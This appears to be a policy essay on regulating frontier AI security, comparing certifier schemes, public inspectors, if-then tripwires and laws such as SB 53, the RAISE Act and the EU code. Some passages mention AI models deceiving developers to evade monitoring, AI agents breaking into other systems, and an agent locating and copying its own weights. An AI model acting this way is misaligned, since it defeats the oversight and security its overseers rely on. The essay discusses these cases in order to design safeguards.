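California has tried to turn the idea into law with SB 813. In an early version, the attorney general would have approved the certifiers, and a certificate would have been a defence against claims for injury or property damage. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), an analysis of that version, pointed out that the bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier itself. Certifiers would also have audited their own independence from the industry. The analysis warned that immunity gives companies less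 reason to be careful. The state's Chamber of Commerce and its consumer attorneys both opposed the bill.

By May 2025, legislators had weakened the protection, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025). Courts would presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, but victims could try to prove otherwise. A later California Legislature analysis describes a new state commission that would choose the organisations. Legislators have since passed a version that provides for independent assessments of AI models, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*. BSA, a software industry group, objected that California might diverge from international standards.

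Some critics worry more about the effect on the government. Leicht, in *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, fears that it could gradually lose its capacity for oversight. The Dispatch similarly warns that officials would have less reason to understand the technology or keep in touch with experts. A commission that could no longer judge a laboratory's defences could not judge a certifier either. Leicht also thinks the government might withdraw the most strategically important models from private oversight, which are the ones spies most want.

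An industry body with legal powers would avoid competition between certifiers. Lawfare points to FINRA, which regulates American securities brokers under rules that the government can approve or change. Every major frontier developer except xAI already belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that coordinates work on risk. To become a body like FINRA, the Forum would need legal authority, compulsory membership and government oversight. The electricity grid is regulated in a similar way. Compulsory membership would fix FASSO's main weakness, which is that developers can stay out.

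### Government or private inspectors

Someone has to check that companies follow the rules, whoever writes them. In June 2026 OpenAI published a plan for a federal law that would require yearly audits by private firms, with each developer hiring its own auditor. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) questions the need for private auditors. They are useful when there are too many companies for the government to inspect, as with cloud services, but there are only about five frontier developers, and few firms are qualified to audit them. Government inspectors could be ready sooner, would not be paid by the companies they inspect, and could work more easily with classified information.

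This argument seems strong for security, where much of the relevant knowledge about foreign spies is secret. It is weaker if the government can't hire good inspectors. According to Khan, a draft House bill implies about $100 million a year for CAISI. That is $20 million per frontier developer, but CAISI would also have to write standards, develop new tests and coordinate with other agencies. Khan expects the main difficulty to be paying for scarce experts and classified computing facilities. Many of those experts would come from the laboratories they would inspect, so a government inspector would need conflict-of-interest rules as much as a private one.

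OpenAI's plan would also require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and a developer could release its model if CAISI missed its deadline. As Khan points out, this check would be weakest when CAISI had the most work. A short extension would be a more cautious default. Eight days after OpenAI's plan, Anthropic proposed a stricter system, modelled on aviation regulation, in which the government could block or reverse a release.

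Neither kind of release test would do much to stop theft, because a spy can copy a model while it is still in the laboratory.

Funding public inspectors would be useful under most of these designs, since even private certifiers need someone to supervise them. Narayanan and colleagues found that most of the five AI governance proposals they compared depended on people with AI skills, though the proposals disagreed about which techniques best reduce risk. A legislator unsure which design to choose could therefore start by funding inspectors.

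### Which beliefs suit which design

The table matches each design to the beliefs that best support it.

| What the legislator believes | Design that fits |
|---|---|
| Catastrophe is a serious danger, companies won't prevent it, and officials are competent and honest | SAFE-AI, with a higher cap on fines and SL5 for the top tier once it is achievable |
| Catastrophe is unlikely, but models that handle state secrets must be trustworthy | SecureAI |
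| Most companies would be careful if their rivals were too | FASSO, or a body like FINRA if some would refuse to join |
| Companies have good reasons to protect their models but lack intelligence and vetted staff | Voluntary cooperation |
| The main danger is misuse by customers, and private certifiers would be strict | Ball's licensed certifiers |
| Catastrophe is a serious danger, but officials might abuse their power | Binding standards with independent inspectors and penalties that only a court can impose |

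The last combination is the hardest to satisfy. FASSO would limit officials' involvement, but the company this legislator feared most could refuse to join. SAFE-AI would cover that company but would let a politically appointed board shut down a laboratory's work.

One answer is to divide SAFE-AI's powers. Congress could set the required level of protection, licensed private inspectors could check it, and the government would have to persuade a judge before suspending a company's operations. A judge would take longer than a regulator, so enforcement would have to rely more on fines. This legislator should therefore want fines capped at much more than 2 per cent of revenue, even though they trust the government less than SAFE-AI's supporters do.

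Someone who thinks officials are honest but careless might instead accept the power of suspension but want inspectors to read security plans at the company without taking copies. This would remove one target for spies without weakening the standards.

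## Writing rules that tighten or loosen with the evidence

A legislator can choose the design that best fits their beliefs and later find that those beliefs were wrong. One way to limit the harm is to decide now on stricter duties for companies that take effect only if a particular capability or event appears.

### Agreeing on a condition

*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes commitments under which a developer must have safeguards Y in place if its AI model has capability X, and must delay the model if they aren't ready. Companies can adopt these commitments voluntarily, and regulators could enforce them. Karnofsky calls capability X a "tripwire". People who think a model will soon cross it can expect safeguards soon, while people who think no model ever will can expect to pay for little more than the tests.

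The break-even test helps explain why the sceptic and the worried person might accept the same rule. In the earlier example, the sceptic put the yearly chance of catastrophe at 0.1 per cent. Suppose the sceptic also sees a 2 per cent chance that a model will cross the tripwire this year, and no danger unless one does. For the sceptic, the chance of catastrophe after a crossing must then be 0.1 per cent divided by 2 per cent, or 5 per cent. The worried person put the yearly chance at 5 per cent and might think a crossing 80 per cent likely, which implies a 6.25 per cent chance afterwards. The strict rule was the best choice when the chance of catastrophe was above 3.3 per cent, so only the worried person wants it today, but both should want it once a model crosses the tripwire.

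Real sceptics may be harder to satisfy. Blake, a sceptic in the FRI's study, would hardly have changed his estimate of the risk even if evaluators had found that models could survive in the wild, so a tripwire based on that finding would not be much of a compromise for him. Legislators should therefore ask sceptics in advance which findings would change their minds about a security rule.

Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023 and has a personal interest in it. He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has financial exposure to both Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies already had policies of this kind when he wrote, so a law modelled on those policies might suit them better than it would suit their rivals.

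### One security rule, step by step

Karnofsky's main example is a tripwire for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses it if its advice would give a malicious person a substantial chance, such as more than 10 per cent, of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He imagines someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. Once a model crosses the tripwire, the developer could deploy it only where determined users would reliably fail to get this advice, and store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights.

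He does not say who should run the tests or how long a company should have to comply. A law could settle these details as follows.

1. CAISI gives each frontier model a set of biology questions at several points during training. If the model does worse than people working without AI, it is unlikely to replace an expert adviser, and the testing stops there.
2. If the model does better, CAISI commissions a laboratory trial. Beginners attempt the hardest steps with a harmless substitute for a dangerous pathogen, half of them with the model's help and half without.
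3. The good score on the questions also starts a six-month deadline for the company to reach SL3, the level meant to stop crime syndicates. Government penetration testers check the result.
4. If the company misses the deadline, it can't release the model or train it further until it passes.

If the trial showed that the model had already crossed the tripwire, the ban in the fourth step should start at once, because the model could be stolen before the deadline. Karnofsky would go further and forbid the company to store such a model without adequate security. Deleting a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars would be drastic, so the law might let the company keep one encrypted copy on a machine with no network connection.

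The trial by Hong and colleagues shows how the second step might work. Beginners who used AI models were no more likely to complete the core tasks than those who didn't, so those mid-2025 models would probably not have crossed the tripwire. Yet according to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. The companies may have acted earlier than necessary, but the trial's results came out only in 2026, when newer models had overtaken the ones it tested. Quick tests can cause false alarms, but the results of thorough tests may come too late for the model tested.

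### Whether to wait for evidence

Part of Bengio and colleagues' "evidence dilemma" is the risk that early action will entrench measures that don't work. An if-then rule reduces needless burdens on companies, because dormant duties cost them little, but it does less to prevent entrenchment. A measure that Congress chooses today may be useless by the time a model crosses the tripwire. The law should therefore state an outcome, such as keeping crime syndicates away from the weights, and let a regulator update the methods.

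Researchers disagree about how much evidence governments need before they act. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that "highly committal" policy should require a high standard of evidence for the risks. They wanted research on marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to that of existing technology. They also wanted a blueprint that matched policy responses to different conditions in society. Transformer, a publication about AI, compared this blueprint to if-then commitments.

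Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that too high a standard of evidence makes governments neglect some risks, because the existing evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot had threatened users in 2023. Some harms are also much easier to measure than others, and many researchers have taken money from technology companies. A good safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before it exploded on its tenth flight. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more research to delay regulation.

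Casper and colleagues also criticise the 2024 article for not disclosing that five of its authors had ties to companies that regulation might affect. Readers should know about those ties, but the ties don't make the article's argument wrong. The article also called for incident reporting and evaluations, although Casper and colleagues say it gave regulators no particular role in them.

Their own proposal separates substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with AI, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. They accept that weak evidence can justify postponing substantive rules. But they argue that weak evidence is a reason to adopt process rules, because these rules can produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such measures, including registering models, reporting incidents and documenting security practices. By their count, the only one the United States had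 fully adopted by February 2025 was a government institute to study AI.

Strict security fits this argument poorly. SL5 is a process rule by Casper and colleagues' definition, since it governs how a company builds its models. But they defend process rules partly because they are usually cheap, and SL5 is not. SL5 is therefore also "highly committal", and Bommasani's demand for good evidence seems reasonable there. That demand seems much less reasonable as an objection to making companies document their security, which is all that Casper and colleagues' list requires on this point. A legislator could require the documents now and the expensive protection only if a tripwire is crossed.

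### What should set off the stricter duties

A tripwire can rest on things other than a model's capabilities.

| Trigger | Main advantage | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Developers can estimate it before training | It dates quickly and misses small but capable models |
| Measured capability | It is closest to the danger | Developers may avoid looking, and models outgrow tests |
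| Developer's size | It changes slowly and covers the whole company | It misses small developers |
| Incidents | They are hard to dispute | They come after the harm, and companies may not notice or report them |

A threshold set at a fixed amount of training compute soon stops singling out frontier models. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the compute used to train frontier systems has doubled about every six months. At that rate it grows tenfold in 20 months, so a threshold that once covered only the largest models would then also cover models trained with a tenth of the compute used for the new leaders.

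The same threshold can miss capable models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, cite OpenAI's small reasoning models, which use extra computing power while working on an answer. In early 2025, a few months after the release of the full-size o1, o3-mini matched it in mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the mini models are unlikely to have crossed the commonly proposed threshold of 10^26 FLOP. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the threshold regimes it compared imposes duties based on the computing power a model uses after training.

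Legislators would also have to decide whether to count the computing power used for failed training runs or for generating artificial training data. Casper and colleagues still defend compute thresholds for duties such as registration, where a mistake means some company does unnecessary paperwork. Their argument is fairly convincing for those duties, but not for expensive security. SAFE-AI uses compute to decide which companies must keep out foreign states, so its mistakes would be much more serious.

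Measured capability is a better guide to how much protection a model needs. But according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, a developer has less reason to look for dangerous abilities if finding one brings heavier duties. Compulsory government tests would help, although the company's own researchers would still know best where to look. Vague wording is another problem. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, cites the phrase "meaningfully improved assistance" in OpenAI's 2023 policy, which observers could reasonably interpret in different ways.

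Tests can also become too easy. Within about a year, for example, models went from failing all of AISI's expert-level hacking exercises to passing most of them. The first success would have been a useful warning, but once several models can pass most of the exercises, the scores are little help in deciding which of them needs the strongest protection. It therefore seems better for a statute to specify the ability to be tested and let the regulator replace the test.

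Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer to regulate by the size of the developer. Their sample law would cover anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development for advanced, general-purpose AI. The leading companies change more slowly than their models, so legislators would have to update this trigger less often. It would also let regulators examine how a company vets its staff and protects valuable algorithms, which aren't specific to any one model.

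A company could try to split its spending among subsidiaries, but banking law already has tests for common control, and regulators would have few companies to watch. Small developers are a bigger problem. Pistillo notes that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reported a training cost of under $6 million for a model that it said beat leading American models on several benchmarks. DeepSeek's total research spending would have been higher, but the case suggests that a capable developer might spend much less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they don't have a very good answer if dangerous capabilities spread to many smaller developers.

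Incidents can persuade people who are not convinced by forecasts. For example, OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face would have been a reasonable trigger for stricter isolation of AI agents, because it was serious and public but did limited damage. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives companies two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026).

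But companies may not notice a theft, or may choose not to report it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites evidence that few people comply with some mandatory reporting rules, such as those for reactions to vaccines. It suggests starting with a narrow list of reportable harms, reviewing the list regularly, and offering incentives such as legal protection to those who report. Even if companies reported every incident, the reports would give regulators no warning if the first incident was catastrophic.

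Since each trigger fails in a different way, a law could use each for a different purpose. The developer's size could determine who must take the tests, and the results could determine the required security level. The law could also require smaller developers to register if they use enough compute, so that the regulator at least knows they exist. A serious incident could raise the required security level if the tests had missed something.

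### Leaving time to build the defences

A company can't build an isolated data centre in the week after a worrying test, so the first warning has to come before the model is dangerous. Karnofsky recommends a buffer, with safeguards becoming compulsory when tests suggest a model is getting close to the tripwire. A framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, which Zhang and colleagues describe, uses "yellow lines" for early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risks. Under the European code, companies also define at least one level of risk that no current model has reached and estimate when their models might get there.

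How early the warning must come depends on how fast models improve and how long the security takes to build. According to Bengio and colleagues, AI agents could reliably complete some half-hour coding tasks by early 2026, up from tasks of under 10 minutes a year before. Suppose this task length keeps tripling each year and models become dangerous when they can do 18-hour tasks.

| Time needed to build the security | Warning point if task length triples yearly | Warning point if it grows eightfold yearly |
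|---|---|---|
| Two years | 2 hours | 17 minutes |
| Six months | About 10 hours | About 6 hours |

Task length is only a rough measure of danger, and the 18-hour figure is arbitrary. But the table shows that if security takes two years to build and progress is fast, the warning must come when models can do only a tiny fraction of the dangerous task. A warning that early would probably produce many false alarms. The SL5 Task Force's goal of being able to activate SL5 within six months would allow a much later and more accurate warning.

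Preparing that option costs money before any model crosses a tripwire, which weakens the original compromise. The sceptic agreed to pay for tests and would now also have to help pay for pilot facilities and security research. These are still much cheaper than full SL5, and having the option is valuable even if no one is certain it will be needed.

More detailed tests could also give earlier warnings. Pistillo suggests breaking each dangerous capability into "precursory capabilities", the simpler skills it requires. For instance, an agent must be able to find its own weights and get permission to read them before it can copy them to another machine. Standards bodies such as NIST could agree on a list of these skills and revise it as they learned more. Testing for them would be more precise than waiting for the complete ability, but the warning might still be short if a new model acquired several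 at once.

Karnofsky concedes that testers will probably never be able to rule out completely that a model has a tripwire capability, and that people who think the danger is huge and imminent are unlikely to find such a system conservative enough. Those people have a good case for requiring SL3 immediately, since it is fairly achievable and protects against dangers that nobody has thought to test for.

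### Who can move the tripwire

People who set a tripwire may be tempted to change it when a model gets close to triggering it. The forum post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* describes commitments people might have made in 2020, such as a promise to pause if AI showed behaviour that appeared deceptive or misaligned. Models have since shown such behaviour, and the post argues that companies should now pause as if they had made that promise.

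A sceptic could fairly object that the imagined wording was too loose, because behaviour that looks deceptive in a test may be harmless. But a company could raise the same objection to any tripwire that became inconvenient. Voluntary policies are especially easy to change, as Anthropic showed when it dropped its pledge to pause. A statute is harder to weaken, though companies can still lobby legislators or the regulator who chooses the tests.

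As a safeguard, the regulator could set the test and the passing score before anyone sees a model's results, much as Hong and colleagues registered their analysis plan in advance. The regulator could still correct a bad test, but a more lenient version would apply only to later models, and the regulator would have to publish its reasons. If a test proved too easy, the regulator should be able to tighten it sooner, with a right of appeal to a court.

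Karnofsky also suggests that early voluntary commitments could include an "escape clause" that lets a company stop complying if a less careful rival is close to building a more capable model. This makes some sense for a promise to pause, since pausing could let that rival take the lead. But it would be self-defeating for a security commitment, because a company that relaxed its defences would make it easier for the rival to steal its model.

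### Relaxing a rule

A rule that can only get stricter would be unattractive to anyone who doubts the danger. It would also waste money if the danger turned out to be small. Good reasons to relax it include:

- a comparable model that anyone can download
- repeated trials, with skilled people trying to get the most out of the model, that find no dangerous ability
- better defences outside the company, such as repairs to the software flaws that the model could exploit
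- a cheaper security measure that withstands the same penetration tests

The first of these could apply almost automatically. A company could lower the protection on a model once open models had caught up with it, while keeping SL3 or higher for its newest ones. A model that operates important systems would be an exception, because tampering would still be a danger.

A year without any known theft is weak evidence that a company's defences work. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that someone steals a model in a given year, and the company discovers only one theft in five by the end of that year. If it has discovered nothing, the chance that a theft occurred is 0.08/0.98, or about 8 per cent, which is less than two percentage points lower than before. A failed break-in by a skilled government team would be better evidence.

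Legislators can force themselves to consider such evidence in two ways. They can set a date by which someone must review the rule, which stays in force unless it is changed. Or they can add an expiry clause, which ends the rule on a set date unless they renew it. An expiry clause protects better against an agency that outlives its purpose, but the rule can lapse while the danger remains, as the security standards for chemical plants did.

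Whether a rule should continue or expire by default depends on which mistake would be harder to undo. Theft of model weights is permanent, so the basic duty to protect them should probably continue unless a review finds good reason to relax it. Compute thresholds and capability tests date quickly, so a yearly review would be sensible. Emergency powers, such as the power to shut down a model, are better suited to expiry because officials could abuse them and should have to justify keeping them.

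## Checking the rules in force against the beliefs behind them

Several governments have already decided how strictly to regulate frontier AI, so a legislator can compare the harms they name with the protection they require. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the American think tank CSIS, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks. Nearly all of them call for measures to protect model weights and developers' systems from unauthorised access. They differ much more in which models and harms they cover, and in whether they provide for independent checks.

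The last column of the table gives the belief that would best justify each rule, which isn't necessarily what its authors believed.

| Rule | Harm it names | Security it requires | Attackers it names | Checks and penalties | Belief that would justify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Catastrophes, but also single deaths, violations of rights and damage to infrastructure | Adequate protection for the model and its physical infrastructure | Insiders, outsiders other than states, and others the company expects | European Commission; fines up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | AI can do many kinds of serious harm, and companies need a regulator |
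| California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | A published account of how the company protects unreleased weights | "Internal or external parties" | Attorney general; up to $1 million per violation | Catastrophe is possible, but the state mainly lacks information |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as California | Much the same as California | None in particular | A new state office and the attorney general; up to $1 million per violation | The same as California |
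| Illinois's SB 315 | Much the same as California | A published framework that covers cybersecurity | None in particular | Yearly independent audits from 2028 | Catastrophe is possible, and someone should check what companies say |
| California's SB 813 | Risks from AI in general | None | None | State-approved auditors, whom nobody has to hire | Companies will pay for an audit that outsiders trust |
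| White House accord | Cyber, biological and chemical threats; models that hack | Internal controls on models | The model itself | An outside auditor and a board committee; no penalty | Companies will protect the public without compulsion |
| British policy | Threats to national security and public safety | None specific to frontier AI | None | Voluntary government tests; no penalty | Expert testing helps while the government decides what to require |
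| China's rules on generative AI | Illegal content and threats to the state or social order | A security assessment for services that could influence opinion | None for weights | Regulators, who can suspend a service | The main danger is what a model tells the public |

### California's disclosure law

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts a risk as catastrophic only if the harm could come about in one of three ways: a model gives expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evades its developer's or user's control. The harm thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion match those in Anthropic's draft federal bill.

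A large developer must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers. The law sets no minimum level of protection, so a company could probably meet this duty by honestly describing SL1 defences.

The company must then follow its own framework, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if it doesn't. This makes its promises legally enforceable but also gives it a reason to promise less. A company that promises SL4 and achieves SL3 breaks the law, while a less secure company that promises SL2 and achieves it does not. A company can also weaken its framework without anyone's permission, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

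Companies may redact details that would help an attacker or reveal trade secrets. This is sensible, but it means that readers can't judge whether a laboratory's defences are any good. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will have to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The maximum penalty is also small, at $1 million, which a company with $20 billion in annual revenue earns in about 26 minutes.

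These duties are light for a law about catastrophe, partly because the threshold is low. The strict rule in the earlier example cost $5 billion a year and removed 20 per cent of the risk. If the disaster cost only $1 billion, that rule would not be worth having even if the disaster were certain to happen every year. A disclosure law that cost $10 million a year and removed 5 per cent of the risk would break even if the yearly chance of that disaster were 10/(0.05 × 1,000), or 20 per cent.

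For harms close to SB 53's $1 billion threshold, disclosure may be about as much as a legislator can justify. But the law also covers much larger harms, such as an epidemic that kills millions, and disclosure is a weak remedy if the legislator's main aim was to prevent those.

### Why California chose disclosure

California's legislature had passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It covered models that used more than 10^26 FLOP and at least $100 million of computing power. According to CSIS, it would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, and would have placed duties on auditors and on companies that rent out computing power. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, after strong industry opposition.

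When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. This is a reasonable criticism of compute thresholds. But SB 53, which he signed a year later, uses the same compute threshold and exempts smaller companies from its main duties, so the objection can't fully explain why he signed one bill and vetoed the other. A more obvious difference is that SB 53 places a much lighter burden on companies.

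Legislators made SB 53 less strict before passing it. One version, described by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, required yearly outside audits from 2030, a delay meant to give the auditing industry time to grow. Legislators removed that requirement. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, they also made other late changes, including cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removing whistleblower protection for contractors.

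The legislature made a more principled case for disclosure in the law's opening findings. It found that leading companies already published safety frameworks, but that not all developers reported consistently or in enough detail. It wanted to inform the public and the government about serious risks without burdening smaller companies, though it said further laws might be needed if those companies' models became dangerous. It also said safety would depend partly on developers taking care in proportion to the foreseeable risks.

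This fits Casper and colleagues' case for rules that produce evidence, and a person can take catastrophe seriously and still start with them.

However, SB 53 is poorly designed to produce evidence about theft. Developers must report unauthorised access to a model's weights within 15 days, but only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a company discovered that a foreign state had copied its best model, it would usually have no duty under SB 53 to tell California until the theft caused death or injury.

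Loss of control also counts only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count without an injury if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. So the reporting duty might not have covered many of the break-ins by AI agents in 2026. This may help explain why the California attorney general's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on public nuisance and unfair competition law.

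The legislature could fix much of the problem with a small amendment that makes the theft of frontier weights reportable whether or not anyone is hurt. The reports could stay confidential, since SB 53 already exempts incident reports from public records law.

The law also doesn't cover distillation, in which a rival trains a model on another model's answers. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, describes a White House memo from April 2026 that accuses Chinese firms of doing this on a large scale. They reportedly used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude.

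### New York, Illinois and the auditors nobody has to hire

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the condition that legislators amend it to resemble California's law, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*. The statement of intent in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* matches California's almost word for word. Legislators removed an early version's requirement for outside evaluations after fierce opposition, and they also dropped its whistleblower protections.

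New York did keep a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Perhaps more importantly, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that a new office in the Department of Financial Services will be able to make rules. If the office uses that power well, it could make companies' disclosures more specific without a new statute. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation, so developers face little more financial pressure than in California.

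Illinois went further when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law will require large developers to have a yearly audit by an independent third party, which neither California nor New York requires, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. In the Illinois Senate Democrats' statement *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*, the bill's sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, said she wanted safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs". Of the American state laws, this one comes closest to matching the link RAND draws between fear of catastrophe and stricter rules.

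Sources differ on how quickly developers in Illinois must report incidents. CSIS gives 15 days, while the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) gives 72 hours. The second account appeared after Pritzker signed the bill, so it is more likely to describe the final law.

The audits may achieve less than expected. Khan points out that the yearly audits in OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, which builds on the state laws, would test whether a company follows its own framework, but not whether its public reports are complete or its redactions justified. If auditors in Illinois work the same way, they could catch a company that breaks its promises but not one that promises too little. That would still be an improvement on self-attestation, which failed among defence contractors.

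California's other law, SB 813, provides for auditors but does not require anyone to use them. Newsom signed it on 9 September 2026. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to decide how auditors can qualify as "independent verification organizations". They may charge market rates but may not accept fees that depend on an audit's result, and the agency must consider auditors' cybersecurity lapses when deciding whether to suspend them.

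Legislators also removed most of the legal reward for hiring an auditor. They dropped the presumption of reasonable care that was in the May 2025 version, so an audit is now relevant evidence in a lawsuit but does not settle it. This keeps lenient auditors from selling immunity, but it gives companies less reason to pay for an audit. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls the system voluntary and flexible, while McNerney himself spoke of AI agents as real threats to humanity. Illinois might provide more of the demand for audits if developers there choose auditors that California has approved.

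### Europe's smaller harms and larger fines

The EU requires more of companies than any American state does, although its rules apply to much smaller harms. Under the code of practice, serious incidents include a single death, violations of fundamental rights, and serious damage to property or the environment. The size of the disaster these governments fear is therefore a poor guide to how strict their rules are. Europe's rules make more sense if they reflect a belief that AI companies need supervision even when nobody expects a catastrophe.

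The EU AI Act presumes that models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP pose a systemic risk, and the European AI Office can designate smaller models too. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and provide adequate cybersecurity. In May 2026, according to CSIS, Epoch AI estimated that three models were above 10^26 FLOP and about fifteen more were between 10^25 and 10^26. The American laws would cover only the three above 10^26. The count probably misses some recent models whose developers haven't revealed how they trained them.

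The Act gives little detail on what "adequate" cybersecurity means. The voluntary code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, gives more. Companies that sign must set a security goal that covers insiders, outside attackers other than states, and any other attackers they expect. This is roughly SL3. A company that expects foreign spies to target its model must plan for them, but the code doesn't require every company that signs to protect against the most capable states.

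The code also calls for outside evaluations, except when a company can't find qualified evaluators or its model is similar to one already considered safe. Industry groups objected that this went beyond the Act. Yoshua Bengio, who led one of the groups that drafted the code, replied that companies should not "grade their own homework".

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum is $600 million. SAFE-AI, RAND's strictest design, would cap fines at $400 million, so on this measure Europe is already stricter. But the European rules leave a company some room to argue about what counts as adequate protection, while SAFE-AI's regulator could point to specific measures the company had not taken.

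California's SB 1047 was in some ways more ambitious than European regulation. Experts told CSIS that even strong European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time, and European legislators never seriously considered a compulsory shutdown power.

American opponents of strict rules often cite Europe as a warning. Resilient Cyber argues that heavy regulation has held back European technology, and points out that the American and EU economies were nearly equal in 2014 but the American one is now 41 per cent larger. It concedes that energy costs, demographics and fragmented markets also contributed. Most of that gap opened before the AI Act existed, so it is very weak evidence about the cost of protecting model weights.

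Large American developers that sell in Europe already have to meet the European rules. A similar American rule would cost them less than it appears to, and would remove less additional risk, because they would already have done some of the work.

### Britain and China

The British government said in 2024 that it would pass legislation covering developers of the most powerful models. Since then it has relied mainly on AISI, which tests models with their developers' cooperation. AISI has produced some of the best public evidence on what models can do in cyberattacks, so the government has been able to learn about the danger without a statute. But tests of a model's hacking ability reveal little about whether a thief could steal it, and a company that refused to cooperate would face no penalty. Britain's approach suits someone who thinks the leading companies will keep cooperating and that the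 most serious dangers will show up in tests.

China's main rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment for public-facing services that could influence opinion. The assessments mostly cover a service's output, including content that the government considers a threat to the state. General cybersecurity law also applies to developers' networks, but neither set of rules includes a standard for protecting frontier model weights from foreign intelligence services. Some leading Chinese developers publish their weights, so they have much less to protect from theft.

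Officials in China may well worry about catastrophic harm, and companies there have published voluntary frameworks that address it. But China's binding rules mostly reflect a different concern, so a regime can be strict without having strict security rules.

### From deregulation to a voluntary accord

US federal policy has changed direction more than once. Donald Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for removing "red tape and onerous regulation", but it also warned that malicious actors might misuse or steal advanced models. The administration was therefore already concerned about theft when it was most opposed to regulation.

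The Trump administration then tried to stop states from writing their own AI rules. In December 2025 Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some broadband money. The privacy group EPIC argues that a president has no authority to cancel state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In February 2026 the White House called a Utah bill on frontier AI "unfixable", and the bill died in the state senate after passing a House committee without dissent. Its Republican author, Doug Fiefia, had proposed public safety plans and incident reports much like California's, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

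The tone changed after Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos in April 2026. Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, said the White House was studying an order under which companies would release models only after "they've been proven safe". Resilient Cyber reports that he compared this to approving new drugs. CAISI also signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

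The order Trump signed in June made early government access to new models voluntary. But ten days later, according to CSIS, the government used export controls to block people who weren't American citizens from using Mythos and Anthropic's Fable model. So the administration was willing to impose a binding restriction on a frontier model when it could treat the danger as a matter of foreign access, but less willing to require a company to prove that its own defences worked.

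The White House accord of 29 September followed a summer of break-ins by AI agents. Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI each promised internal controls on their models, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the work. The text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* commits the companies to preventing their models from hacking other systems, but none of the four promises mentions protecting model weights from theft.

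The accord doesn't name a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies will meet to agree on standards, so the arrangement is a looser version of FASSO, without certificates that a company could lose. The accord says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops, so signing it doesn't commit anyone to opposing a future statute.

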